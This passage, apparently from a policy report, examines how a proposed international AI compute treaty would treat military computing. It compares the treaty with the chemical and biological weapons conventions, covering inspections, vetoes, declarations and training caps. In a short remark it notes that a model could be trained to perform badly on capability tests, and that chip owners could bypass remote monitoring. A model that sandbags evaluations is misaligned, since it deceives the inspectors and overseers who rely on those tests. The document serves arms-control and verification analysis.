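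These precautions would stop inspectors from copying a secret, but not from remembering it. An agency that trained a model on intercepted messages would have to let international officials read some of them, and even a few could reveal whose communications it had broken into.

### Inspectors or idle chips

Most known military AI work involves running finished models, so a defence ministry would probably notice the rules on chip use more than the limits on training. Under Article VII, states accept continuous checks at every declared cluster. The technical body can choose among inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and devices on the chips.

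Article VII(5) allows for different methods at sensitive sites, which might include more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security during visits. Scher and colleagues admit that "intelligence agencies or militaries may not want any monitoring of their data centers", and they offer the provision as a compromise. It does not exempt these sites, and they insist that someone must still verify that no dangerous AI work happens there. They also worry that other states might see the special treatment as unfair.

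Under Article VII(3), if the technical body decides that current methods cannot give sufficient assurance about some hardware, the operator must switch it off, and inspectors or approved devices must keep confirming that it stays off. The state with 20,000 chips could refuse to explain the past 90 days, but if the technical body could not verify what the chips did next, the state would have to switch them off. This removes much of the advantage of a defence claim, because the state would lose the use of the machines it wanted to keep secret.

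At present, VII(3) would largely cancel the concession in VII(5). Scher and colleagues say chip owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring, so until the technology matures, verification would require either inspectors on site or idle chips. They think secure devices on the chips are probably two to five years away. Whether any instrument can check a classified site without exposing its secrets is a separate technical question. In the meantime, a ministry that kept inspectors at a distance would give the technical body grounds to shut the site down. An intelligence agency that depends on those machines every day might advise its government not to sign.

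The draft also mentions remote switches that would let the agreement's governing council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. Military commanders would have good reason to object even if their own government had a vote on the council, because an enemy could hack the switches and disable their chips at the start of a war.

### Two governments with a veto

A state that suspects another of hiding a training run can request a challenge inspection under Article X. Once the governing body, the Executive Council, approves the request, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials from another party may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But approval requires consensus, and the Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. The draft does not require a suspected member to recuse itself, so either could block an inspection of itself. Under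 the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it.

The United States and China could block other measures as well. The Council needs consensus to find that a state has violated the agreement, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions, presumably including a decision to switch off the chips at one of its own military sites. No other state would have this protection. The United States and China could together send inspectors to a French military data centre, but a French request to inspect an American or Chinese one would fail if the host objected. The draft would therefore be hardest to enforce against the two states with the most advanced AI, even though it counts every state's military compute.

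Some of the agreement's provisions would work without a vote. The continuous checks at declared sites do not depend on a challenge inspection, and both governments would keep using their intelligence services, though Scher and colleagues concede that spying on work inside military facilities may not be feasible. They put some hope in whistleblowers, and Article X would forbid states to prosecute anyone, including officials and contractors, for reporting a hidden cluster or a forbidden run in good faith. An engineer with a security clearance could then lawfully tell the technical body about a secret site, which intelligence agencies would probably resist as strongly as they would resist inspectors.

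If everything else failed, a state with credible evidence could act alone under Article XII. The Council would review the action, but a member that had attacked could veto any finding against itself. Between the United States and China, the draft would then rely on much the same threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. But each side would at least have a register of the other's declared chips and could point to a breach of the treaty.

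The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft avoids the veto with a 15-member council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A majority of eight could approve a challenge inspection of an American or Chinese military site over the host's objection. That would make a secret military training run much riskier, but the two governments would also be less likely to accept such a rule. Scher and colleagues prefer to let the United States and China verify compliance in parallel, which they say would preserve as much of the parties' autonomy as possible.

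## The case for a limited exemption on the chemical weapons model

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all chemical weapons but permits protective work with nerve agent if the state tells inspectors where its army makes the agent and how much, and lets them visit. The convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members, including the United States, China and Russia. Supporters of a limited exemption would set similar terms for defence computing.

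### Purposes and quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its intended purpose rather than by a list of substances. Article II treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", according to the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty. A chemical intended for a permitted purpose is exempt only if its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose.

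Paragraph 9 lists the permitted purposes, which include industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work. They also include protective purposes, meaning work directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. An army may use a toxic chemical for a military purpose that does not depend on its toxicity, such as burning a toxic rocket fuel for thrust. The list also allows law enforcement, including riot control.

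The condition about types and quantities lets inspectors treat an amount as evidence about intent. Many tonnes of chlorine have a use at a waterworks but not in an infantry brigade. If a government says its chemists make sarin, a nerve agent, to test masks, inspectors cannot see what the chemists intend, but they can compare the amount in the store with the amount of testing the laboratory does. *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, explains that this objective test protects against abuse of the test of intent. A state has to pass both tests, so a small amount meant for an attack and a stock far larger than its stated purpose needs both count as chemical weapons.

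Protective purposes in this sense are much narrower than the defence claim a state might make about its AI chips. An intelligence agency that uses a model to summarise intercepted messages is not defending itself against prohibited AI. Its work is closer to the rocket fuel, an ordinary military use unrelated to the banned weapon. The AI counterpart of gas-mask research would be something like building a small hazardous model to learn how to detect or stop one. An AI clause that exempted "defence" would cover both, and so be far broader than the chemical rule for protective work.

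### One tonne and ten kilograms

The convention sorts the chemicals that need the most monitoring into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and includes nerve agents and blister agents such as mustard gas, which have very few peaceful uses. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the Schedule 1 rules.

A state may have Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. This list leaves out law enforcement and ordinary military uses, which Article II includes. The state's total for all these purposes, military and civilian together, may not exceed one tonne at any time, and it may not acquire more than one tonne in a year.

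Most production has to take place at a "single small-scale facility". Each reaction vessel there may hold at most 100 litres, and those larger than five litres may hold at most 500 litres in total. Operators may not set up production lines to run continuously. Because these rules limit the equipment as well as the product, a state would struggle to turn a compliant site into a weapons plant quickly.

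The annex allows some production elsewhere, on terms that depend on the purpose:

| Where a state makes Schedule 1 chemicals | Permitted purposes | Limit per year | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | Within the national tonne | Yes |
| One further protective facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg each | Yes |
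| Small laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g each | No |

Defence work therefore gets closer attention than medical work. Under these rules, a university chemist can make 50 g of a Schedule 1 toxin for medical research without declaration or routine inspection. An army chemist who needs one gram to test a mask must make it at one of the two sites that allow protective work, and the state must declare it. A country can also have several medical facilities making up to 10 kg a year, but only one additional protective facility.

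The annex gives no reason for the difference. One likely reason is that a team that makes nerve agent and studies how it gets through a mask learns much of what a weapons programme would need to know. Small medical laboratories are also more numerous, so inspecting them all would cost more and probably reveal less.

These rules mainly concern production. A laboratory that only receives nerve agent from the single small-scale facility does not have to file its own declaration under them, but the facility must report the quantity, recipient and purpose of each shipment. An AI agreement would similarly need to settle whether sites that only run a model must file declarations, because a ministry could train a model at one site and run copies of it at fifty others.

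### Claims made in advance

A state that wants to open a Schedule 1 facility must send the OPCW its location and a detailed technical description at least 180 days before work begins, and agree on inspection procedures with it before the facility operates. At least 90 days before each calendar year begins, the state declares what it expects to make and for what purpose. Within 90 days after the year ends, it reports how much it made, consumed and still had in storage, and which ingredients it used. It must also describe the production methods for the additional protective facility, but not for a medical facility of the same size.

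Inspectors at the protective facility check that it makes only the declared chemicals, that the quantities are correct and fit the stated need, and that nobody has diverted any. The annex provides for on-site monitoring instruments as well as visits, and bases the frequency of inspections on the risk.

The most useful feature to copy is probably the requirement to declare defence work in advance. A government whose secret nerve agent laboratory is discovered cannot excuse it by saying that the chemists were testing masks, because making the agent at an undeclared site is already a breach. If the same rule applied to compute, the state with 20,000 unexplained chips would have had to make its defence claim before the 90 days began. The other parties would not need to prove that it had carried out a forbidden training run, because failing to declare the site as a defence facility would itself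 be a breach.

The chemical rules also give a defence laboratory little secrecy. The OPCW learns which agents the laboratory makes, how much of each, and why. A state that claims a defence exemption for its AI chips wants to withhold that kind of detail. A drafter would therefore have to adapt the chemical model so that inspectors received locations and totals but not necessarily the content of the work.

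### Declarations in practice

Governments accept these rules, including for military laboratories. According to OPCW (2025), 24 states had 28 Schedule 1 facilities at the end of 2024, and inspectors visited 11 of them during the year. At that rate, each would be visited about every two and a half years. Inspectors went to only about 4% of the 5,072 sites of all kinds open to industry inspections. Visits to Schedule 1 facilities also took more inspector time, averaging 21 inspector-days against eight at an ordinary chemical plant.

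The British facility is at Porton Down, the government's defence research laboratory. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records that the OPCW inspected it in 2025, with no unresolved issues, and has done so every second year since 2013. The energy ministry, not the defence ministry, collects the declarations and sends them to the OPCW. Its public report gives the dates and numbers of inspections but no chemicals or quantities for Porton Down, so inspectors know considerably more about the laboratory's work than the public. An AI agreement could likewise give inspectors details that are withheld from the public.

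Rival powers also file declarations. The advance declarations for 2026 were due on 2 October 2025, and OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 states that filed them. China, India, Iran, Pakistan and the United States all met the deadline, while Belgium, Finland and Serbia were late. Russia is not on the list. A state that plans no production has nothing to file, so Russia's absence is not evidence of a breach, but the list does not show whether a missing state has no facility or has failed to declare one.

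States are less punctual with their reports on past activities, which cover a much wider range of chemicals. In 2024, only 76 of the 102 states that submitted them did so on time. Errors are also common. After 108 of its 200 industry inspections that year, the OPCW recommended that declarations include further information, though it recorded no "uncertainties" about any of the sites. An AI inspectorate would have to tolerate many innocent mistakes without letting a state pass off a hidden cluster as one.

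Article X(4) also requires each state to give the OPCW information every year on its national programme for protection against chemical weapons, whether or not the programme makes any Schedule 1 chemicals. The members' decision on the format, published by the OPCW, lets a state protect sensitive information and mark its submission as confidential. Other members can ask to see the reports.

Compliance with this duty is poor. OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) lists 69 of the 193 members as having reported in 2025, and 17 of those said they had no programme or protective measures. Since the convention came into force, 165 have reported at least once. Six states that filed Schedule 1 plans for 2026 are missing from the 2025 list: Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Serbia, Singapore and South Korea. Some may have reported late or may make the chemicals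 only for research. Still, a yearly statement that nobody inspects seems easy to neglect, and an AI agreement should not rely heavily on one.

A more serious weakness is that rules for declared defence laboratories do not reveal undeclared sites, as Syria's case shows. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and later amended its first declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities and activities with six chemical warfare agents. By the end of 2024, the OPCW had raised 26 issues about the declaration and resolved only seven. A state could likewise obey every compute rule at its declared facilities and train a forbidden model elsewhere.

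### Anaesthetics for the police

The convention's members have also disagreed about what a permitted purpose covers. Article II permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", and most countries keep tear gas for riots. The convention defines riot control agents as unscheduled chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects disappear shortly after exposure ends. The word "including" suggests that law enforcement is wider than riot control, so a government could argue that its police may use other toxic chemicals too. CBW Events, which follows the convention's meetings, writes in a background note that some ambiguous terms in the treaty are "not there by accident".

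In October 2002, militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces filled the building with an aerosol of powerful anaesthetic drugs related to fentanyl and then stormed it. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the drugs. Russia could say that ending a siege was law enforcement. Other governments worried that a state might use law enforcement to justify developing such drugs, building devices to spread them and training people to use them, all of which would also work on a battlefield.

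In a paper published by the OPCW (2018), governments that wanted action warned that chemicals that act on the central nervous system posed "a serious challenge for the Convention". Their opponents objected to the procedure as well as the substance. Dando (2020) quotes Russia's position that members should first study the issue extensively, agree on what terms such as "law enforcement purposes" meant, and then amend the convention. The Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body, put off a decision in March 2020 and recommended one a year later.

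The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, adopted by the full membership on 1 December 2021, states that spreading these drugs as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The decision applies the condition on types and quantities in Article II. The OPCW's scientific advisers had found that such drugs can have a very small safety margin as aerosols, because the aerosol spreads unevenly, people respond differently and the police need it to work fast. A dose that puts one person to sleep may therefore kill someone closer to where it is released.

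OPCW (2021) lists 52 co-sponsors for the decision. The US State Department was too optimistic when it said that countries could no longer hide work on an offensive capability "under the guise" of law enforcement (quoted in Lokmat Times, *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*). The decision covers only aerosols for law enforcement, not other permitted purposes, and it rests on the current state of the science, which the advisers must keep under review. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* notes that Russia was among the ten states that voted against and suggests that the opponents may not feel bound. Some governments took no position on the substance. The State of Palestine (2021), for example, abstained because of concerns about procedure.

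The members took 19 years after the siege to settle one use of one group of drugs, and they managed it only because a large majority was enough. Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, the United States or China could block a similar decision about a purpose it favoured.

The dispute supports using a short, closed list. The general list of permitted purposes in Article II includes law enforcement, and the fentanyl drugs were not in any schedule. If they had been in Schedule 1, Russia could not have relied on law enforcement as a purpose, because the Schedule 1 rules do not include it.

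### Draft terms for AI

The terms below illustrate how the chemical weapons rules might apply to compute. The civilian thresholds come from the MIRI draft, and the other numbers are placeholders.

1. **Named facilities.** A state may designate two facilities for classified defence computing. At least 180 days before either begins work, the state gives inspectors its location, chip count, power supply and network layout. Defence computing anywhere else follows the ordinary rules, and the state must account for it in full.
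2. **Closed list of purposes.** The state may use these facilities to run finished models for intelligence analysis, military planning and logistics, to train models for one narrow task such as sorting radar returns, and to test its defences against hostile AI. No other purpose qualifies.
3. **Capacity ceiling.** The two facilities together may contain no more than 2,000 H100-equivalents. The general limit on the size of a training run still applies to them.
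4. **Advance notice.** At least 90 days before each year, the state tells inspectors how much compute it expects to use for each listed purpose, with separate figures for training and inference. Within 90 days of the year's end, it reports the actual figures.
5. **Yearly unclassified statement.** The state publishes the total compute used, the purposes it served and the name of the responsible ministry.
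6. **Stricter treatment than civilian users.** Civilian operators register clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and report training runs above 10^22 FLOP. The state registers defence clusters above four H100-equivalents and reports every training run at a designated facility.

Under these terms, the cluster of 20,000 chips could not qualify, because it is ten times the permitted size and the state did not designate it in advance. The other parties could establish a breach from the chip count and the register, without learning what the machines had computed. A cluster of 2,000 chips would be within the ceiling and could still do useful work. But at the same utilisation as before, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days, so the ceiling alone would not prevent a forbidden run.

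Inspectors would have to check the permitted facilities through managed access, which means inspecting under agreed limits that let the host hide secrets unrelated to what is being checked. The MIRI draft's provision for sensitive sites sets no separate quota for classified work. The illustrative terms would give a ministry more certainty about what it could keep secret, in exchange for a limit on how much of its computing it could keep secret.

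The closed list would need much more careful drafting than this. States could come to interpret "military planning" as broadly as they did "law enforcement", or might describe a general-purpose model as a set of narrow ones. Exclusions could reduce the problem, for instance by barring any model trained at a designated facility from writing software or operating without a person's approval. Governments would still disagree about borderline cases, and somebody would have to settle them faster than happened under the chemical convention.

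The technical terms would also become outdated. According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), members first amended the convention's lists of chemicals in 2019, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. The convention had been in force for 22 years by then. The additions included Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England the year before. If training methods keep improving at the rate that MIRI's researchers cite, a fixed ceiling in H100-equivalents would allow much more capable work within two or three years. The agreement would therefore need a scheduled review, but the states with the largest military programmes would have a reason to resist lowering the ceiling.

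Stricter treatment for defence may be the hardest term to get accepted. With a threshold of four H100-equivalents, an army would have to register even a single eight-chip server. A threshold of zero would be closer to the chemical rule but absurd for hardware that armies may one day put in vehicles and aircraft. The argument for somewhat stricter treatment is that outsiders have fewer other ways to learn what a classified site does. A commercial developer has customers, investors and employees who can change jobs and talk about their work, while a military laboratory lacks most of these.

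Defence ministries also gave up less under the chemical convention than they would under an AI agreement. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American chemical stockpile in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature, and the army had little planned use for nerve agent beyond protective work. That work needed almost none of what the convention prohibited. Former possessor states declared about 70,500 tonnes of the most dangerous category of chemical weapons and withdrew only 2.9 tonnes of Schedule 1 chemicals, about 0.004% of that total, from their stocks for permitted purposes. Armed forces want AI for their daily operations and expect to use more of it each year, so a ceiling low enough to matter would deprive them of something they value.

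## Whether defensive work can be told apart from prohibited work

A limited exemption would work only if inspectors could tell the defence work it allowed from the work the agreement prohibited. Chemical weapons inspectors can at least compare a laboratory's stock with a limit in the treaty. The distinction is harder to draw for biological weapons, because their treaty sets no amounts and has no inspectors, and vaccines and weapons involve much the same research. Over half a century, governments have made some defence claims about biology that were false, others that were probably true, and some that nobody could confirm or refute.

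### A ban that depends on justification

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March 1975, banned states from making or keeping biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only their use, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, as reproduced by NTI, bars states from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic measures, such as vaccines, prevent disease.) *The Biological Weapons Convention*, a commentary from the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the prohibition is therefore not absolute. An army may keep a small sample of anthrax to test a vaccine, but keeping the same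 sample for use in a bomb would be illegal.

Analysts call this principle the general purpose criterion. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), its great advantage is that the ban stays relevant whatever science produces, so it covers even germs that nobody has discovered yet. The drawback is that outsiders have to judge what the work is for.

The Chemical Weapons Convention starts from the same principle but adds lists of chemicals and maximum amounts. Limits on amounts would help less in biology, because a state that legally keeps a small sample of a germ could later grow a large stock from it. An inspector who finds only the sample therefore learns little about what the state intends.

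The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate to judge whether work is defensive. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the talks stopped. A state that suspects another can ask for a meeting of the members under Article V, or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into its own laboratories.

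### Yearly reports with few readers

Members exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, instead of undergoing inspections. They agreed to begin these exchanges in 1986 and greatly expanded the forms in 1991. UNODA's *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) lists the current forms, which cover topics including high-security laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. In Form A, part 2, a state with a biological defence research programme describes the programme's aims, main research areas, funding and contractors. For each main site, it gives the location, laboratory floor space, number of staff and policy on publishing results.

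A ministry might agree to tell the other parties that a classified computing site exists and how big it is, but not what the staff have found.

The duty to report is weak. UNODA says every member is required to take part, but Shearer, Potter and colleagues, who interviewed 53 diplomats and other experts for *BWC confidence-building measures*, note that the reports are not a legal obligation and that members disagree about whether they must file or are only encouraged to. In every year before 2021, fewer than half of the members filed.

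Participation has improved since then. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives 106 reports for 2023 and 113 for 2024. By December 2025, the year's total had reached 117, the sixth record in a row (CBW Events, 2025), or about 62% of the 189 members. The totals overstate how many states describe a biodefence programme, because a state can tick "Nothing to declare" for any form and still count as having reported.

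Few people regularly use the reports. The United Nations transcript *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025) includes a survey of about 60 participants, mostly national officials, at a 2024 workshop. Of these, 29% never looked at other countries' reports, 30% hardly ever did, and only 7% read them regularly. The convention has no body that analyses the reports, and outside researchers cannot analyse most of them because about 65% of the states reporting in 2025 chose to keep theirs from the public. Daniel Feakes, who heads the small UN unit that collects the reports, reminded delegates at the sixth session that members had not designed them for judging compliance.

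He also said that many of the officials who compile the reports have no legal power to demand information from the rest of their government. A compute declaration would have the same problem if a trade or technology ministry had to file it. Unless a national law required the defence ministry to supply its figures, the official filing it might leave out military computing without knowing it existed.

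Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been trying to strengthen it since 2023 through a working group that decides by consensus. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a conference of all members will consider the result in 2027. If delegates don't agree on the whole document, their agreement on individual paragraphs lapses. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, warned that the whole process could implode.

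Even if adopted, the draft would set up another working group to discuss compliance and verification, without providing any inspectors. In February the United States proposed that this group concentrate on the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing weapons, and many delegations objected that verification should cover more of the treaty. By August the delegations had agreed on most of the topics but were still arguing about whether any future arrangements could be legally binding. After 51 years in force, the convention still has no agreed way to test a claim that work is defensive.

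### Problem 5

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that held the convention's official texts, expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. It also had a real defence programme, known as Problem 5, whose scientists worked on vaccines, diagnosis and treatment to protect the population from a biological attack. The health ministry ran Problem 5, and much of the work took place in anti-plague institutes, which also tracked natural outbreaks.

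The offensive programme had its own laboratories, many of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation, but it also drew on the defensive programme. The anti-plague institutes supplied the military with samples of dangerous germs and trained some of the offensive programme's scientists. Most staff at the anti-plague institutes knew nothing about the weapons. Managers at the offensive institutes told many junior employees that they, too, were working on defence.

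After a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, American and British experts visited four of the organisation's sites in January 1991. Their hosts said the work was defensive, but the visitors did not believe them, mainly because the production capacity and test facilities were far larger than defence required. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the offensive programme existed, and Russia declared on one of the yearly forms that offensive work had continued from 1946 until March 1992. The Soviet Union had submitted these forms since they began in 1987 without disclosing the programme.

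A foreign inspector visiting a Problem 5 laboratory could have correctly concluded that its scientists were making vaccines, but this would not have been evidence about the rest of the country. Similarly, a state might truthfully show that one cluster ran models for its intelligence analysts while it trained a forbidden model elsewhere. The permitted site could even help the forbidden one by training engineers for it or generating training text for its model. An agreement would therefore need some check on what leaves a defence site as well as on what happens there.

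### Seventeen tonnes of growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its biological weapons. Iraq replied that it had none. When the first biological inspection team arrived in August, Iraqi officials admitted to military research but falsely claimed that it was defensive.

The UN Special Commission's inspectors took four years to disprove this. Their best evidence came from suppliers' records. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to culture bacteria, and by early 1995 the inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the missing 17 tonnes would have lasted them at least 85 years.

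In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for offensive use. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected that August. Only then did Iraq admit that it had also loaded the agents into bombs and missile warheads.

The inspectors made their case without proving what any Iraqi scientist had intended, by showing that Iraq's explanation did not account for the amount of growth medium it had imported. Inspectors under an AI agreement could make the same comparison with chips and electricity. But a ministry could explain a surplus of compute more easily than Iraq could explain its imports, because there is no obvious limit to how many documents an intelligence agency might want a model to process. If the ministry said it had used 20,000 chips for 90 days to process intercepted messages, outsiders would have no benchmark like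 the hospitals' 200 kg to check the claim against.

The inspectors in Iraq also had powers that no AI agreement is likely to grant, because neither the United States nor China would accept them. The Security Council had authorised the commission to go anywhere and question anyone, and Iraq had lost a war and was under severe economic sanctions.

### The American projects of 2001

In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects to assess biological threats. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a model of a small Soviet germ bomb. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed, and had made only harmless bacteria in it. The Defense Department also planned to reproduce a modified form of anthrax that Russian scientists had described,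 to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

The Bush administration said that all three projects were fully consistent with the convention. Article I allows protective work, and the government argued that it could not protect people from weapons it did not understand. Nobody has produced evidence that the United States meant to use any of the work in an attack, so its motive was probably defensive, as it claimed.

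Critics questioned whether the motive was enough. The second paragraph of Article I bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use germs "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Unlike the first paragraph, on the germs themselves, it makes no exception for protective work, so critics argued that a state may not build a germ bomb even to study it. They also pointed out that the United States had left the projects out of its yearly reports, and that it would hardly have accepted the same explanation from Iraq or Iran. Some officials in the Clinton administration, under which the work began, had worried that the bomb project broke the treaty.

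The United States had earlier read that paragraph fairly strictly. Switzerland had reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the ban covered, since hardly any equipment is useful only for germ warfare. According to the ICRC, the United States objected that states should not make such decisions alone. It thought the ban covered items whose design showed they could have no use except germ warfare, or that their makers intended to be capable of that use. A copy of a Soviet germ bomb seems to fit this description, but a government lawyer could still reply that the agency had designed the copy for measurement, not for hostile purposes.

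By then the main facts were public, but the question remained open because nobody has the authority under the convention to answer it. More disclosure would have reduced the suspicion but could not have settled what the convention's words meant. A description of the vaccine test would also have shown an enemy what American scientists feared. Officials told the newspaper that the wish to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the inspection protocol that July.

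An AI agreement would face the same dispute if it allowed defence work without defining it. A ministry that wanted to protect its networks might train a model to break into them, and that model could also break into other people's networks. The draft terms for a limited exemption allow a state to "test its defences against hostile AI", and the negotiators would have to decide whether that includes building the hostile AI.

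### Laboratories in Ukraine

In 2005 the US Defense Department signed a published agreement with Ukraine's health ministry to help secure dangerous germs and detect outbreaks. Over the following years the department paid for equipment, training and building work at Ukrainian public health and veterinary laboratories. In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the two governments of using these laboratories to develop biological weapons.

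The UN's head of disarmament told the Security Council that she knew of no such weapons programme, but that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Russia then requested a formal meeting of the members under Article V, which took place that September, according to CBW Events (2022). The meeting ended without agreement. In November Russia asked the Security Council to set up a commission of inquiry. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

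Russia has continued to make such accusations. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of running more than 300 suspect laboratories in Asia, Africa and Europe, but offered no supporting documents. Russia has also proposed that states report their military laboratories abroad, and in August it was still pressing the working group to consider this.

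Disclosure did not protect the United States from the accusation, and the published list of partner laboratories made it easier for Russia to name places. It probably helped with other governments, because the public record gave them a reason to doubt Russia. But ten abstentions fell well short of clearing the United States, and no inspector could clear it. The United States has also raised suspicions about China. Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* lists China's statement that it complies with the convention alongside a 2024 American report that Chinese research could have weapons applications, and the public cannot settle that dispute either.

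An honest state with a secret computing site would run a similar risk. Even if it disclosed the site and its size, a rival could claim that the site was a cover for prohibited training. The state would benefit from inspectors who could publicly confirm its account, if it could satisfy them without showing them the secret work. How much it would have to show them depends on what the agreement prohibits.

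### Three rules and what they would reveal

The disputes about biology are hard to resolve because the legality of the work depends on its purpose. An AI agreement need not rely on purpose. It could cap the compute used in training, ban models with certain capabilities, or ban certain uses of models.

Under a training cap, such as the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP, the state only has to show that no training run exceeded the cap. It can keep the purpose of its runs secret because the cap applies regardless of purpose. Inspectors would still need ways to distinguish training from inference and to measure the size of a run, but they would not need to know whether the chips were processing Chinese or American cables.

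A ban on capabilities might prohibit any model that can break into well-defended networks without human help. Inspectors would have to test the model, or watch the state's own staff test it, and would learn something about its strengths in the process. A finding that the model lacks this ability would be hard to trust, because testers may fail to find the instructions that bring it out, and a developer could train the model to do badly on the tests. Further training could also add the ability a week later, so the inspectors would have to come back.

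Negotiators could instead ban particular uses, such as launching a large attack without a human decision. The understanding on keeping humans involved in major military operations, which Bessent described after the November summit, is a rule of this kind. To check compliance, inspectors would need to know what commanders asked the model to do, what it produced and who acted on the result, so armed forces would have to reveal their operations as well as their technology. The checks would also have to continue for as long as the model existed, because past compliance doesn't rule out a later violation.

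The table shows what a state would have to demonstrate for four kinds of defence work.

| Defence work | Cap on training compute | Ban on capabilities | Ban on uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an existing model on intelligence data | The chips did no large training run | The model has passed the tests | What analysts ask for and how they use the answers |
| Adapting an existing model to classified data | The extra training stayed below the limit | The adapted model has passed the tests again | What the adapted model is for and who uses it |
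| Training a narrow sensor model | The run stayed below the limit | The model can do only its narrow task | Which commanders or weapons receive its output |
| Training a new general model | The run stayed below the limit | The model passes tests during and after training | Every later use is permitted |

#### Running an existing model

A cap suits this work best. Under a cap, an agency that only runs a finished model could keep its data, its questions and even the model's name secret, because it does no training. A capability ban would require the agency to identify the model. That might be acceptable for a commercial model that inspectors had already tested, though they would need to confirm that the agency was running that version unchanged. A ban on uses would require the agency to reveal what its analysts were looking for, which is often its most sensitive secret.

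Reinforcement learning complicates this because it mixes inference with training. A cluster could spend 90 days generating a model's attempts at problems, without changing any parameters, and then send those attempts to another site for training. If the cap counted only the arithmetic that changes parameters, a developer could move most of a large run outside the cap. If it also counted the attempts, the state would have to show that the output of its "intelligence" cluster had gone to analysts and not to a training site, so it would still have to disclose a little about the cluster's purpose.

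#### Adapting a model to classified data

Suppose an agency trains an existing model of 100 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of its own documents. This takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 25 minutes on the 20,000 chips, and is just large enough for the MIRI draft to require a report.

Compute is calculated from the size of the model and the number of tokens, not from what the documents contain, so a simple compute cap would let the agency withhold the documents. The MIRI draft requires supervised access to them because its inspectors must also approve the content of a run. Negotiators who wanted military support could drop that requirement and still enforce the cap.

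Capping compute or banning uses would be somewhat less safe than banning capabilities. A small amount of extra training can make a general model considerably better at a particular task, such as hacking. A capability ban would cover this if inspectors tested the model again afterwards. A compute cap would miss it, and a ban on uses would miss it until somebody used the model to attack a network.

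#### Training a narrow sensor model

A model that sorts radar returns might have one billion parameters and train on the equivalent of 100 billion tokens. Training it would take 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 76 seconds on the cluster. The state could easily meet a cap. But a claim that the cluster did nothing else for 90 days would not be credible, because the chips could have trained the model about 100,000 times in that period. The comparison that exposed Iraq would work here because a narrow model, unlike intelligence analysis, has a plausible size.

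The radar model is probably harmless, but testing its capabilities would be awkward. To confirm that it can only recognise aircraft, inspectors would have to feed it data and examine the output. They might then discover which aircraft it fails to recognise, and that information would be valuable to a foreign air force. Enforcing a ban on certain uses could be just as intrusive. The same model can warn a city of an attack or guide a missile, so inspectors would have to trace where its output went.

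#### Training a new general model

The three rules differ most on defensive work. Under a cap, only the size of the run matters, so a ministry would gain nothing by proving its motive was defensive.

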